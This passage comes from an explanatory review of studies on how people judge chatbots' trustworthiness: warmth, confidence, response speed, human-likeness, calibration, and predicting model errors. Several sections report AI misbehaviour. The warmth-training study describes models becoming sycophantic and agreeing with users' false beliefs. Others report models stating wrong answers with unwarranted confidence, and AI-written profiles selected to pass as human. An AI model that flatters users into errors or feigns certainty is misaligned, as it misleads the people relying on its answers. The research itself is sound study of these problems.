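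In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people in Los Angeles, most of them students, had more than 2,000 exchanges with a version of Google's Gemini. About half of them used a chatbot instructed to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence. For the others, the instructions set the same three levels of cognitive empathy (working out what the user was thinking or feeling) and affective empathy (appearing to share the feeling). Each participant tried all nine combinations and rated each on seven-point scales. The table shows how much the average rating changed between the minimal and the maximal level.

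| Quality | Change in human-likeness | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.3 | +0.6 |
| Competence | no significant change | +2.3 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Affective empathy | +0.5 | no significant change |

So a chatbot that appears to share the user's feelings can seem more human but be trusted no more. Competence can raise trust a lot without making the chatbot seem more human. This agrees well with the results of Colombatto and colleagues, and the direction of cause is clearer here because the researchers varied the qualities directly. Warmth did raise trust, but only about a quarter as much as competence.

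The people who gave these ratings saw every version, so the caution about the medical chatbots applies here too. The competence result is also less surprising than it looks, because the low-competence instructions made the chatbot less capable and less coherent, and people are right to trust a chatbot less when it talks incoherently. We can't learn from this design how people would judge a chatbot that sounded competent but wasn't.

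Most of the increase in trust came between the minimal and medium levels. Between medium and maximal, only competence still made a significant difference to trust, and the difference was small. If that pattern holds generally, making an already pleasant chatbot warmer will do little to raise trust.

The largest experiment on human-like design is consistent with this. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, first had 1,100 people in ten countries chat in their own languages with GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model. Asked on a questionnaire whether the chatbot was conscious, 75 percent placed it on the conscious side of the scale. But when asked to describe in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned consciousness. More people mentioned how well the conversation flowed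 (32 percent), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24 percent) and how fast it replied (23 percent). Questionnaires may therefore prompt people to attribute minds to chatbots when they would not otherwise have thought to.

The team used these answers to design more and less human-like versions of the chatbot, and tested them with 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. The most human-like version had a name such as Alex and a picture of a person. It was warm, used casual language, asked friendly follow-up questions and varied its response time irregularly. The least human-like version had a picture of a robot and stuck to neutral facts. All the participants knew they were talking to a language model.

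Participants then played a trust game for real rewards. In the standard version, a player decides how much of a sum to give a partner, the amount given grows, and the partner decides how much to return. Giving a lot pays off only if the partner is fair. People entrusted practically the same amount to the most and least human-like chatbots, and the sample was large enough to rule out a difference of more than a fifth of a standard deviation. The human-like design did lead people to write more to the chatbot, and it wrote more back.

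Schimmelpfennig and colleagues attribute the null result to people rating the human-like version as no more competent or intelligent than the other. The other two experiments suggest the same explanation. All four researchers on the Schimmelpfennig study worked at Google Research at the time, and Google sells chatbots, so it has an interest in finding that a human-like manner is harmless. But they published the conversations, so others can check the work.

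The null result supports only a narrow conclusion. The human-like version scored just 0.4 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale, because the plain version was also GPT-4o, which talks fluently regardless of the picture beside it. The increase wasn't statistically significant in Egypt, India or Japan, although the paper's abstract describes it as reliable in all the countries. Where the design barely changed how human the chatbot seemed, it could hardly have changed trust that way. The conversations also lasted about four minutes and concerned everyday topics such as food. Giving a chatbot some points after discussing cooking with it is quite different from believing its answer about a medicine.

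The effect may also differ by country. The human-like design raised stated trust among Brazilians, but one version of it lowered stated trust among the Japanese. The Japanese result is unexpected given the common view that Japanese culture is comfortable with spirits in objects. However, the study had only about 100 people per version in each country and made many comparisons among countries, versions and measures, so some such differences would turn up by chance. The researchers call these results exploratory.

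A smaller experiment found that a chatbot's warmth affects whether people accept its answers. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Half the participants had a warm chatbot and half a neutral one. The chatbot answered every question, and the researchers made sure that three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could look things up elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

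When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more than with the neutral one. Warmth seems to have increased agreement without changing how often people checked the answers. Some participants checked everything and others nothing, depending mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, such as how much they trusted them. This result reflects worse on social intuition than a general increase in trust would, because people agreed more with answers they should have rejected.

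Two differences might explain why warmth mattered here but not in the trust game. Participants needed the chatbot's help, since few people know the answer to such questions, and somebody who is unsure may lean on whatever is available, including a pleasant tone. The trust game also tests whether people expect a partner to be fair, not whether they believe what it says. On the other hand, this experiment is much smaller, with about 600 wrong answers shared between the two chatbots, and the result needs repeating. (Whether warm chatbots are wrong more often is a question for the next section.)

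*Talking body* mentions an earlier experiment in which a "smiling" voice increased people's trust in an artificial agent and sustained it even when the evidence showed that the agent didn't deserve it.

### False health advice and the machine heuristic

A conversational manner might also raise trust by making people forget what they believe about machines. The machine heuristic is a rule of thumb about machines in general. In its positive form, people assume that machines are exact and unbiased, so they will trust a computer with a sum. In its negative form, people assume that machines work mechanically, can't make subjective judgments and don't notice emotions, so they will not trust a computer with a diagnosis.

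Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested this on 477 people who believed they were helping to try out a new AI health assistant. McVerry (2026) describes the procedure in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, written for Penn State, where Sundar works. Each participant chose a prompt from a list and received false information in reply, for example that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Some used a highly conversational version of the assistant and others a less conversational one. They then rated how credible the assistant was.

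People found the conversational version more credible, even when the claim was absurd. Although everyone knew the assistant was an AI, they were also less inclined to apply the negative machine heuristic, or the usual doubts about machines, to the conversational version. Liao and Sundar conclude that this is why they trusted it more.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Liao and Sundar presented the same experiment at a conference under nearly the same title, and in that abstract they attributed the increase in trust to social presence, the feeling that somebody is there. Both explanations may be true, since a person who feels that somebody is there has less reason to think about machines. But the researchers varied only the style of conversation and measured several beliefs afterwards, so it is difficult to establish which of those beliefs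 led to the increase in trust.

The experiment also offered some participants a way to check the claims. One group saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, another had to click a button to check it before going on, a third could click if they wished, and a fourth had no such option. The icon alone did not reduce trust. People who clicked to check found the information less credible. About half of those who could choose clicked, and they may have been more doubtful to begin with, so part of the difference probably existed before they clicked.

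All the health claims in this experiment were false, so the higher credibility ratings were clearly a mistake. But the experiment doesn't show whether a conversational manner also makes people worse at telling true claims from false ones. If it raises belief in all claims equally, it would help people who were too sceptical of good answers. To find out, researchers would have to give some participants true claims in the same two styles. Yazan and colleagues did use both right and wrong answers, which is one reason their experiment is informative despite its size. The Penn State participants also didn't have to act on the advice, and someone who rates a claim about ginger as fairly credible in a survey might still go to an oncologist.

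### Believing that the partner is an AI

In nearly all these experiments, people knew they were dealing with a program. To test how people would have felt about the same words from a person, researchers use label experiments, in which they keep the text the same and change only what people believe about its source.

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports the two online studies of closeness described earlier. The participants, all German-speaking students, thought they were taking turns with a live partner, but the researchers had collected the replies in advance. Some came from real students and others from PaLM 2, an older Google model that had made up six fictional students. For the comparison of labels, 334 participants answered personal questions, and the researchers told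 some of them that their partner was human and others that it was an AI. Either label could go with either kind of reply, so some people read a student's sincere memories and believed a machine had generated them.

Participants rated closeness by choosing among nine pictures of two increasingly overlapping circles. Those who believed their partner was human averaged 4.2, and those who believed it was an AI averaged 3.7. The gap is real but modest, with the label explaining about 1.5 percent of the variation. The AI group also wrote shorter answers, averaging 182 words compared with 198. Even with the AI label, people felt about one point closer to their partner at the end than at the start, nearly the same gain as with the human label.

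The published averages imply that the model's advantage over human partners, described earlier, almost disappeared when replies were labelled as AI, with both kinds of reply averaging about 3.7. The formal test for this pattern was not significant, so it may be noise. A real effect would make sense, because the advantage came largely from self-disclosure, and a childhood memory means less as a disclosure if people think it comes from an AI, which never had a childhood.

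Kleinert and colleagues attribute the lower closeness to weaker motivation, since people who wrote less also felt less close. But people might equally write less because they feel less close. The AI label also made the replies odd, because participants who had just learned that their partner was an AI then read that it was a 25-year-old student. Some may have felt less close because they had caught it in a falsehood, and a chatbot that talked openly as a chatbot might reduce closeness less.

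This experiment can't show how closeness relates to trust. The researchers had planned to measure trust with a trust game, but 47 percent of the participants handed over the maximum amount, which left too little variation to analyse. Other research on labels has also found that people respond less warmly to AI. Kleinert and colleagues cite an experiment in which people read replies to a description of an emotional situation. They preferred the AI-written replies until they learned where the replies came from, and then their preference reversed. *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, 2026) reports that two meta-analyses found that customers react more negatively to automated agents than to human ones, but that the difference is smaller than researchers had assumed.

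These results count against the view that social intuitions respond only to the manner of a message. People responded differently to the same words depending on what they believed about the writer, and how much Colombatto's participants followed advice varied with how intelligent they believed ChatGPT to be. Some of this adjustment is reasonable. Warm words from a friend are evidence of affection because friends don't usually bother to write them unless they care, and someone who thinks a program generated the words is right to treat them as weaker evidence.

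When people's response to a source depends on what they believe about it, false beliefs can lead them to respond badly. People who have been deceived into thinking a program is a person will respond to it as they would to a person, which is the case for disclosure. People who know they are talking to a program also need accurate beliefs about what it can do, and a label doesn't provide those. Someone who assumes that machines are always exact may even trust a chatbot's invented statistic more after learning that it came from a machine. In the Penn State experiment, participants knew that they were talking to an AI and presumably had some doubts about medical advice from machines, yet a conversational reply was enough to reduce the effect of those doubts.

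## Whether the signs of a reliable speaker hold for language models

People would be right to trust a chatbot's confident or friendly answers more if those answers were more often correct. But developers can change a model's tone through training or a one-line instruction, so a confident or friendly tone may not mean that the answer is better. Researchers have tested several of these cues separately and found that they do not all mislead in the same way.

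### Confidence and length

A person's confidence is some evidence that they are right. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, cite research showing that people are typically more confident when they are more likely to be correct. Groups make better decisions than their individual members only if the members tell each other how sure they are. A long explanation is probably evidence too, because someone who doesn't understand a subject soon runs out of things to say about it.

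Models acquire a confident tone for other reasons. They train on text that mostly sounds authoritative and rarely expresses doubt, and the later training that turns them into assistants tends to make them more overconfident, as Yona, Geva and Matias explain in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026). Instructions can also change the tone. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 about a moving cart that hits a second cart and sticks to it. The model correctly answered that the carts then have the same velocity. It gave a sound explanation when the researchers told it to mention that it was sure, but when they told it to mention that it was not sure, it said the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together.

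A model has something that works like confidence, because it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues scaled the probabilities of the letters A to D to add up to 1, and used the probability of the chosen letter as the model's internal confidence. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true". Chatbot users normally see only the text, not these numbers.

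The 301 participants, all in the United States, each read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered exam questions from high school to professional level. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, answered the trivia questions.

Two measures show how good such estimates are. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between how confident people are and how confident they should be. To calculate it, a researcher sorts the answers into bins according to people's estimates, finds the difference in each bin between the average estimate and the proportion of correct answers, and averages these differences, giving larger bins more weight:

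ECE = Σ (n/N) × |average estimate − proportion correct|

Here n is the number of answers in a bin and N is the total number of answers. The other measure, the AUC ("area under the curve"), is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and an AUC of 1 means every correct answer got a higher estimate than every wrong one.

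Suppose a user reads ten answers. The user gives five of them a 90 percent chance of being correct, and three of the five are. The user gives the other five a 70 percent chance, and two of those are correct. The estimates are 30 points too high in both bins (90 instead of 60, and 70 instead of 40), so the ECE is 0.30. There are 25 ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The correct answer has the higher estimate in 9 pairs, the lower estimate in 4, and the same estimate in 12. Ties count as half, so the AUC is (9 + 6)/25, or 0.60. If the user took 30 points off every estimate, the ECE would fall to zero, but the AUC would stay at 0.60 because the order of the estimates would not change.

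This invented user tells right answers from wrong ones about as well as the real participants did. The table shows results for the 122 people who read the models' ordinary explanations.

| Model | Questions | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

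People's estimates were also less well calibrated than the models' internal confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. But the researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models' confidence was low, and GPT-3.5 got only 55 percent right and PaLM 2 only 50 percent. People used to easier questions might reasonably have expected higher accuracy. The selection of questions doesn't explain the low AUC, since mixing safe and doubtful answers should, if anything, make them easier to tell apart.

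In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the models' explanations and whether they were worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of the models' internal confidence. People gave higher estimates to answers that sounded surer and to longer ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest version contained only the answer and the stated level of confidence. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest version, so the extra words made people more confident without helping them spot errors.

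Believing somebody who claims to be sure is normally sensible, but in this experiment the claim carried no information about whether the answer was correct. To estimate what would happen if it did, Steyvers and colleagues went back to the existing participants' estimates and kept only those made when the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, for example when an answer with low internal confidence began with "I am not sure". These estimates had better calibration and AUC than those made with the ordinary explanations.

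In lens-model terms, this suggests that people weighed the cue reasonably well, and that the ordinary explanations revealed little about whether an answer was correct, at least to readers without expertise. A physics teacher would probably have noticed more errors. When these participants had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, they chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the model.

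Better wording didn't make participants' own answers more accurate either. Someone who learns that an answer is doubtful still doesn't know which of the other three is right. Outside an experiment, they could look up the right answer, so the warning would be more useful.

### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all three of these models several times. Yona and colleagues argue that newer models make fewer factual errors mostly because they store more facts, not because they have become better at separating their correct answers from their wrong ones. They collected published AUCs for models' confidence on factual questions and found that most were between 0.70 and 0.85, similar to what Steyvers and colleagues measured. But the models named with these figures include GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, which are also out of date.

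The evidence for more recent models is less direct. On a set of short factual questions, most leading models rarely declined to answer, and so gave many wrong answers. Models that made fewer errors did so by declining more often, which meant they also withheld some correct answers. A model that could separate its right answers from its wrong ones could withhold only the wrong ones, but none came close to doing so.

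In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model with an error rate of 25 percent and an AUC of 0.71 had to withhold 52 percent of its correct answers to reduce its error rate to 5 percent. With an AUC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28 percent. The share of correct answers withheld became small only when the AUC was at least 0.95.

They only conjecture that models can't separate truth from error much better than this, and they acknowledge that some researchers expect better methods to find a stronger signal inside the models. They also cite studies showing that reasoning models, which generate a long series of intermediate steps before answering, often make more factual errors but express their confidence more accurately. The argument concerns only models that answer without looking anything up, whereas many chatbots now search the web. A chatbot that finds the answer in a good source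 will often be right about facts its model doesn't store.

If a chatbot sounds equally confident in every answer, greater accuracy makes its tone better calibrated but no more useful for finding the errors. So people may correctly learn to trust newer chatbots more and still be unable to tell which answers are wrong.

Yona and colleagues want models to hedge only when their internal confidence is low. They warn that a model could instead learn to imitate hedging, for example by expressing doubt whenever a question mentions an obscure person. Such hedging would still be somewhat informative, because models make more errors about obscure people, but it wouldn't warn readers when the model is confidently wrong about famous people.

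### Speed

A person who answers immediately usually seems sure. In Colombatto and Fleming's first experiment, 113 people watched another person and a robot choose which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern. The researchers generated both sets of choices from the same records of real people's accuracy and response times, so neither was more accurate or faster. Observers rated quicker choices as more confident, whether the person or the robot made them.

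They also rated the robot as more confident overall, at 54 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 46 for the person. The difference persisted when the researchers called the machine a computer algorithm and showed no picture of it (57 and 48), and when the task was to pick the country with the larger population (63 and 59). The ratings did not differ overall when the task was to recognise emotions in faces. In another experiment, people who could change their choice after receiving advice did so more often when they thought the advice came from an algorithm.

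The final experiment helps explain why. Participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79 percent of the time and the other 54 percent. The researchers then made the two equally accurate. Participants still rated the algorithm that had started out more accurate as slightly more confident (59 versus 55). So people infer confidence partly from what they already believe about competence. Colombatto and Fleming suggest that this could become circular if people then take the apparent confidence as further evidence that the answers are right.

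The starting belief is reasonable, since machines are better than people at many tasks with a right answer. It was wrong in these experiments because the researchers had made the machines and the people equally good. The experiments used robots and simple algorithms, not chatbots.

A slow answer can be a sign of either doubt or care. *Response Time and Algorithmic Predictions* reports seven studies with 1,928 participants. Participants thought slow predictions were more accurate than fast ones when a person made them, but less accurate when an algorithm did. They took slowness as a sign of effort in both cases, but apparently thought effort improves only human predictions.

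A study from New York University suggests that people judge chatbots' response times more as they would a human's. Participants asked a chatbot for advice or creative help and received the answer after 2, 9 or 20 seconds (Washington Square News, 2026). The researchers assigned the delay at random, and it didn't affect the content. Those who waited two seconds tended to find the answers less thoughtful. According to Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better*, the study had 240 participants, and they also rated the fastest answers as less useful. This doesn't directly contradict the research on algorithms, since people may want different things from a sales forecast and from advice about a decision. They might also find an answer more thoughtful without believing it's more accurate.

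In ordinary use, a chatbot's speed depends on the size of the model, the length of the answer, the hardware and how many other people are using it. These factors are weak evidence of whether a particular answer is right. Reasoning models may be an exception because they can generate more intermediate steps for harder questions, so a long delay might indicate difficulty. But a developer who has read the New York study could add a few seconds to every answer, and users couldn't distinguish that delay from one caused by a hard question.

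### Warmth

Warmth is a different cue from confidence. Psychologists treat it as a cue to whether somebody means to help or harm, not to whether they are right. Kind people also tell white lies and soften bad news. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, investigated whether models have the same problem.

The researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 responses. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each response in a warmer style, with more empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings, and to keep the facts the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten responses: GPT-4o itself, two sizes of Llama, Mistral Small and Qwen. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer than the originals.

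The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) tested language models, and versions of them trained to be warm, with questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original versions had error rates between 4 and 35 percent, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. In the paper's example, most models reject the false belief that coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warm model might call coughing an "interesting response".

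The average increase was 7.4 points on plain questions, well below the 10 to 30 points mentioned in the paper's abstract. The increase was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France. It was only 5.2 points when users expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. The original models were already sycophantic, meaning they agreed with users at the expense of accuracy, and the warm models were more so.

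Any additional training might damage a model, so the researchers ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smaller Llama, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. In the most informative check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and the error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, also tended to increase errors, but the increase was smaller and less consistent.

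Given these checks, the cause is probably warmth or something closely connected with it. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold responses may also differ in other ways. The models date from 2024, and companies with more elaborate training methods may be able to avoid the problem. The study doesn't show that every warm chatbot is less accurate than every cold one.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest one possible reason why training on the rewritten responses would make a model less accurate, even though the responses were supposed to contain the same facts as before. Training changes the numbers inside a model that determine both its style and its content. People often comfort and agree with each other at the same time, and models learn from what people write. Making comforting phrases more probable may therefore also make agreement more probable, whether or not the user is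 right.

Another possible cause is the preferences of human raters. Developers often ask people to compare answers, then train a model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. Suppose a model gives 100 friendly answers and 100 blunt ones, and 80 of each are correct. Thirty of the correct blunt answers contradict the user. Raters dislike these, so training replaces them with friendly but wrong answers that agree with the user. There are now 130 friendly answers, of which 80 (62 percent) are correct, and 70 blunt ones, of which 50 (71 percent) are correct. Friendly answers are now more likely to be wrong than blunt ones, although nobody wanted the model to be less accurate.

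Ibrahim and colleagues compared whole models, so their result applies most directly to someone choosing between two chatbots. They did not test whether a single chatbot's warmer answers are more often wrong, as in the invented example. Yazan and colleagues' participants accepted a warm chatbot's errors more readily than a neutral one's, so a warm chatbot that also makes more errors would mislead people in two ways. But someone who has learned to discount praise from kind friends already has a suitable intuition. Social intuition would mainly mislead people who take kindness as a sign of accuracy, and they would sometimes make the same mistake with their friends.

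### Sounding human

How human a text sounds affects who people think wrote it, and the label experiments found that this affects how they respond. It doesn't show whether the text is true. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) asked 4,600 people to judge whether a person or an AI had written the descriptions in online profiles of Airbnb hosts, freelancers and people on a dating site. The AI profiles came from versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 customised by training on tens of thousands of real ones.

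In the three main experiments, participants were right between 50 and 52 percent of the time, practically the same as guessing. Offering money for accuracy didn't help, and neither did telling people after each profile whether they had been right. But they agreed with each other slightly more often than chance would predict, so they seemed to share some mistaken rules.

To find these rules, the researchers followed the lens model and compared the features that predicted people's judgments with those that predicted who had actually written the text. The table shows how the odds changed with each feature.

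| Feature of the text | Odds that people judged it AI-written | Odds that it was AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | +11% | +23% |
| Repetitive content | +8% | +47% |
| Conversational words | −5% | −10% |
| Grammatical problems | +5% | −15% |
| Rare word pairs | +4% | −33% |
| Long words | +3% | −22% |

People interpreted the first three features correctly but gave too little weight to repetition. They interpreted the last three backwards. They also took first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, although these features did not reliably indicate the source. A simple rule that used only nonsense and repetition, as judged by other readers, would have been right 59 percent of the time. This failure differs from the one in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments because useful cues, though weak, were available and people weighed them badly.

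Jakesch and colleagues showed that a program can exploit these rules. They generated many profiles and selected those with the features that people associate with human writers, which didn't require a more capable model. In three further experiments, people judged the selected profiles to be human 66 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for profiles that humans had written.

But people can learn better rules. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people to classify 300 English non-fiction articles, some written by humans and others by newer models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing was wrong about only one article. These five did well even when the researchers had disguised the AI articles by paraphrasing them or making them sound more human.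 They relied heavily on particular words but also noticed subtler patterns.

The two studies differ in ways that probably explain the contrast. Jakesch and colleagues trained their models to imitate profiles and showed each participant at most 16 short texts. Today's chatbots have a recognisable style unless someone instructs them otherwise, and a whole article gives a reader more evidence than a short text. Frequent users also get a kind of feedback that Kahneman and Klein's account requires. They see many texts that they know are AI writing because they requested them. Requesting a text doesn't show them whether it is accurate, though. The five readers were very good at recognising AI writing, but there is no reason to think they were equally good at finding its factual errors.

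### Why the signs stay honest among people

Signs of a reliable speaker can be informative among people partly because they are harder to produce for those who lack the quality they indicate, an idea that biologists and economists call costly signalling. A student who hasn't understood collisions will struggle to write a hundred fluent words about them, and an applicant who writes a good letter has probably had some education or taken some trouble over it. A language model, however, needs about as much computing to generate a hundred fluent words for a wrong answer as for a right one. People can also now use models to write their letters and profiles, and Jakesch and colleagues point out that this may make tone and writing skill less useful for judging other people too.

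Colleagues stop listening to someone who is repeatedly sure and wrong, so people with a reputation to protect have a reason to say "I'm sure" only when they are fairly certain. This works best among people who meet again and remember what was said, and less well with strangers. A chatbot has no reputation of its own to lose, and although its developer does, users are more likely to judge the product as a whole than to hold the company responsible for a particular "I'm sure". Training could partly substitute for reputation by teaching a model to hedge when its internal confidence is low. Yona and colleagues cite several promising early attempts, but say that models are still poor at this.

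People also reveal doubt without meaning to. Colombatto and Fleming cite research showing that response times, movements and intonation can show how confident a speaker is. People don't fully control these signs, which makes them hard to fake. A text chatbot has no voice or body, and one that speaks can sound hesitant whether or not its answer is doubtful.

The probabilities behind a model's answer are the closest thing it has to an involuntary sign. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, they separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the participants could. But most chatbots don't display these probabilities, and Yona and colleagues say there is growing evidence that training a model to be an assistant makes them less accurate.

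## Whether people can predict where a model will fail

Someone who can't tell from a chatbot's tone which answers are wrong might still be able to guess from the questions. People often do this with each other. A plumber may sound equally sure about pipes and tax law, but most customers know to check the answer about tax law. In their January 2025 essay *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that experience with human mistakes is a poor guide to the mistakes language models make.

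Schneier and Sanders say that human mistakes are fairly easy to anticipate. People make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, so most would get calculus problems wrong. Their mistakes cluster, so one mistake in calculus makes others likely. They make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted, which is why casinos rotate their dealers. And people who are bad at calculus often answer "I don't know" when asked about it. Schneier and Sanders say that a model, by contrast, makes mistakes at seemingly random times, without clustering in any subject, and states them as confidently as its correct answers. A model might be as likely to fail a calculus question as to propose that cabbages eat goats. They consider this weirdness, rather than the frequency or seriousness of the errors, the main difference between models' mistakes and people's.

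The essay gives examples but no measurements. Most of the differences it describes can be tested, though, and some fit the later evidence much better than others.

### Checking the differences

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that models tended to fail on the problems that people found hard. It compared people with several models on 160 problems that required them to infer an explanation. People were correct 82.5 percent of the time on the problems that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got right, but only 48 percent of the time on those it got wrong, which is worse than guessing. Across all the models, the correlation between how well models and people did on a problem was 0.67. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that many different models made much the same errors on everyday reasoning problems. In 15 of 22 comparisons,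 the answers of one small model, Gemma-4-12b, matched individual people's answers as well as people's answers matched each other's.

But some model errors would surprise anyone who judged by human difficulty. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used puzzles in which the solver finds words that fit certain letters. Models missed the word "loll" 98 percent of the time, although 83 percent of people found it. They also missed "data", "toon" and "papa" more than 92 percent of the time, although these words were clearly in their vocabulary. Such errors aren't random when several models share them. Puzzle difficulty was more similar between models than between any model and people, though the two comparisons used somewhat different measures.

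The evidence on whether errors cluster by subject is thinner. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical economics paper, describes models as having areas of competence and areas of error, and notes that small changes in wording or formatting can turn success into failure. If that is right, errors cluster in areas that don't match the subjects people divide knowledge into. A user who finds an error in one of a model's chemistry answers would then learn little about how reliable its other chemistry answers are.

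Whether errors are random also matters for correcting them. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question several times in slightly different words and combining the answers, which a human expert would not put up with. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) gives a way to see when this should work. It splits a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

On a multiple-choice question, bias is the tendency to pick the same wrong answer, and variance is the tendency to pick different answers when asked repeatedly. Suppose a model picks the right answer six times out of ten and spreads its other four picks among three wrong answers. A user who asks ten times and takes the most common answer will usually be right. But if the model picks the same wrong answer nine times out of ten, asking again will only make the user more confident in it. Asking a second model won't help much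 either if it makes the same error.

A model's accuracy can depend on how long a task is, even though models don't get tired. The essay mentions that some models retrieve facts from the middle of a long document less well than from its beginning or end. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed through multi-step tasks. So people who trust a chatbot less after a long session may sometimes be right to, even if they are wrong to think it is tired.

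The claim that models don't admit ignorance is nearly right. All the models Barkan and colleagues tested overestimated how likely they were to succeed at a task, but most could predict their successes and failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Anthropic's Claude models did improve. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave models a graduate economics exam and had each one rate the difficulty of the tasks without solving them. The ratings identified the very hardest tasks, but among the rest they were barely related to how often the model succeeded. Adding a red herring to a task lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 13 percentage points on average, and the drop was largest on tasks the model had rated as easy. A model's warning that it may fail is therefore worth taking seriously, but the lack of a warning is only weak evidence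 that it will succeed.

### What people infer from one answer

Even if a model's errors follow a pattern, users need to know the pattern to predict them. Most learn about a chatbot by trying it on a few questions and guessing how it would do on others. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) describe this guessing with a "human generalization function", which gives a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly after they have seen its answer to another. For example, someone who sees a model solve a college physics problem may expect it to manage elementary arithmetic but draw no conclusion about Japanese literature.

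These guesses affect how well a model performs in practice, because people choose what to use it for. A standard test has a fixed list of questions. When people choose the questions, the model's performance is

Σ h(x|f)·t(x,f(x))

Here f is the model, x is a question and f(x) is the model's answer. The term t(x,f(x)) is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The term h(x|f) is the share of use that goes to question x, which depends on what people think the model can do. The sum is the proportion of correct answers among the questions people ask.

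Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. On a fixed test with equal numbers of all three kinds of question, the first model would score 33 percent and the second 67 percent. But if users correctly see that the first model can do only arithmetic, h is zero for both kinds of calculus, and the model scores 100 percent in use. Suppose users see the second model solve a multivariable problem and conclude that it can do all mathematics. If they use it equally for the three kinds of question, it scores (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 67 percent.

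So the better model can be less accurate in use, even though it can correctly answer every question the weaker one can and more. Out of 300 questions, the better model gives 200 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, while the arithmetic model gives 100 correct answers and its users leave the other 200 questions to someone else. If a wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good, users are better off with the arithmetic model.

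Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalize by collecting 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw whether a model had answered a different question correctly, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to produce a change. BERT, a small language model, could predict fairly well when people would revise after it was trained on these judgments (an AUC of 0.81). Its predictions suggest that people revise more often after a wrong answer than after a correct one. One participant explained that they revised their estimate because the model "had a problem with an easy question".

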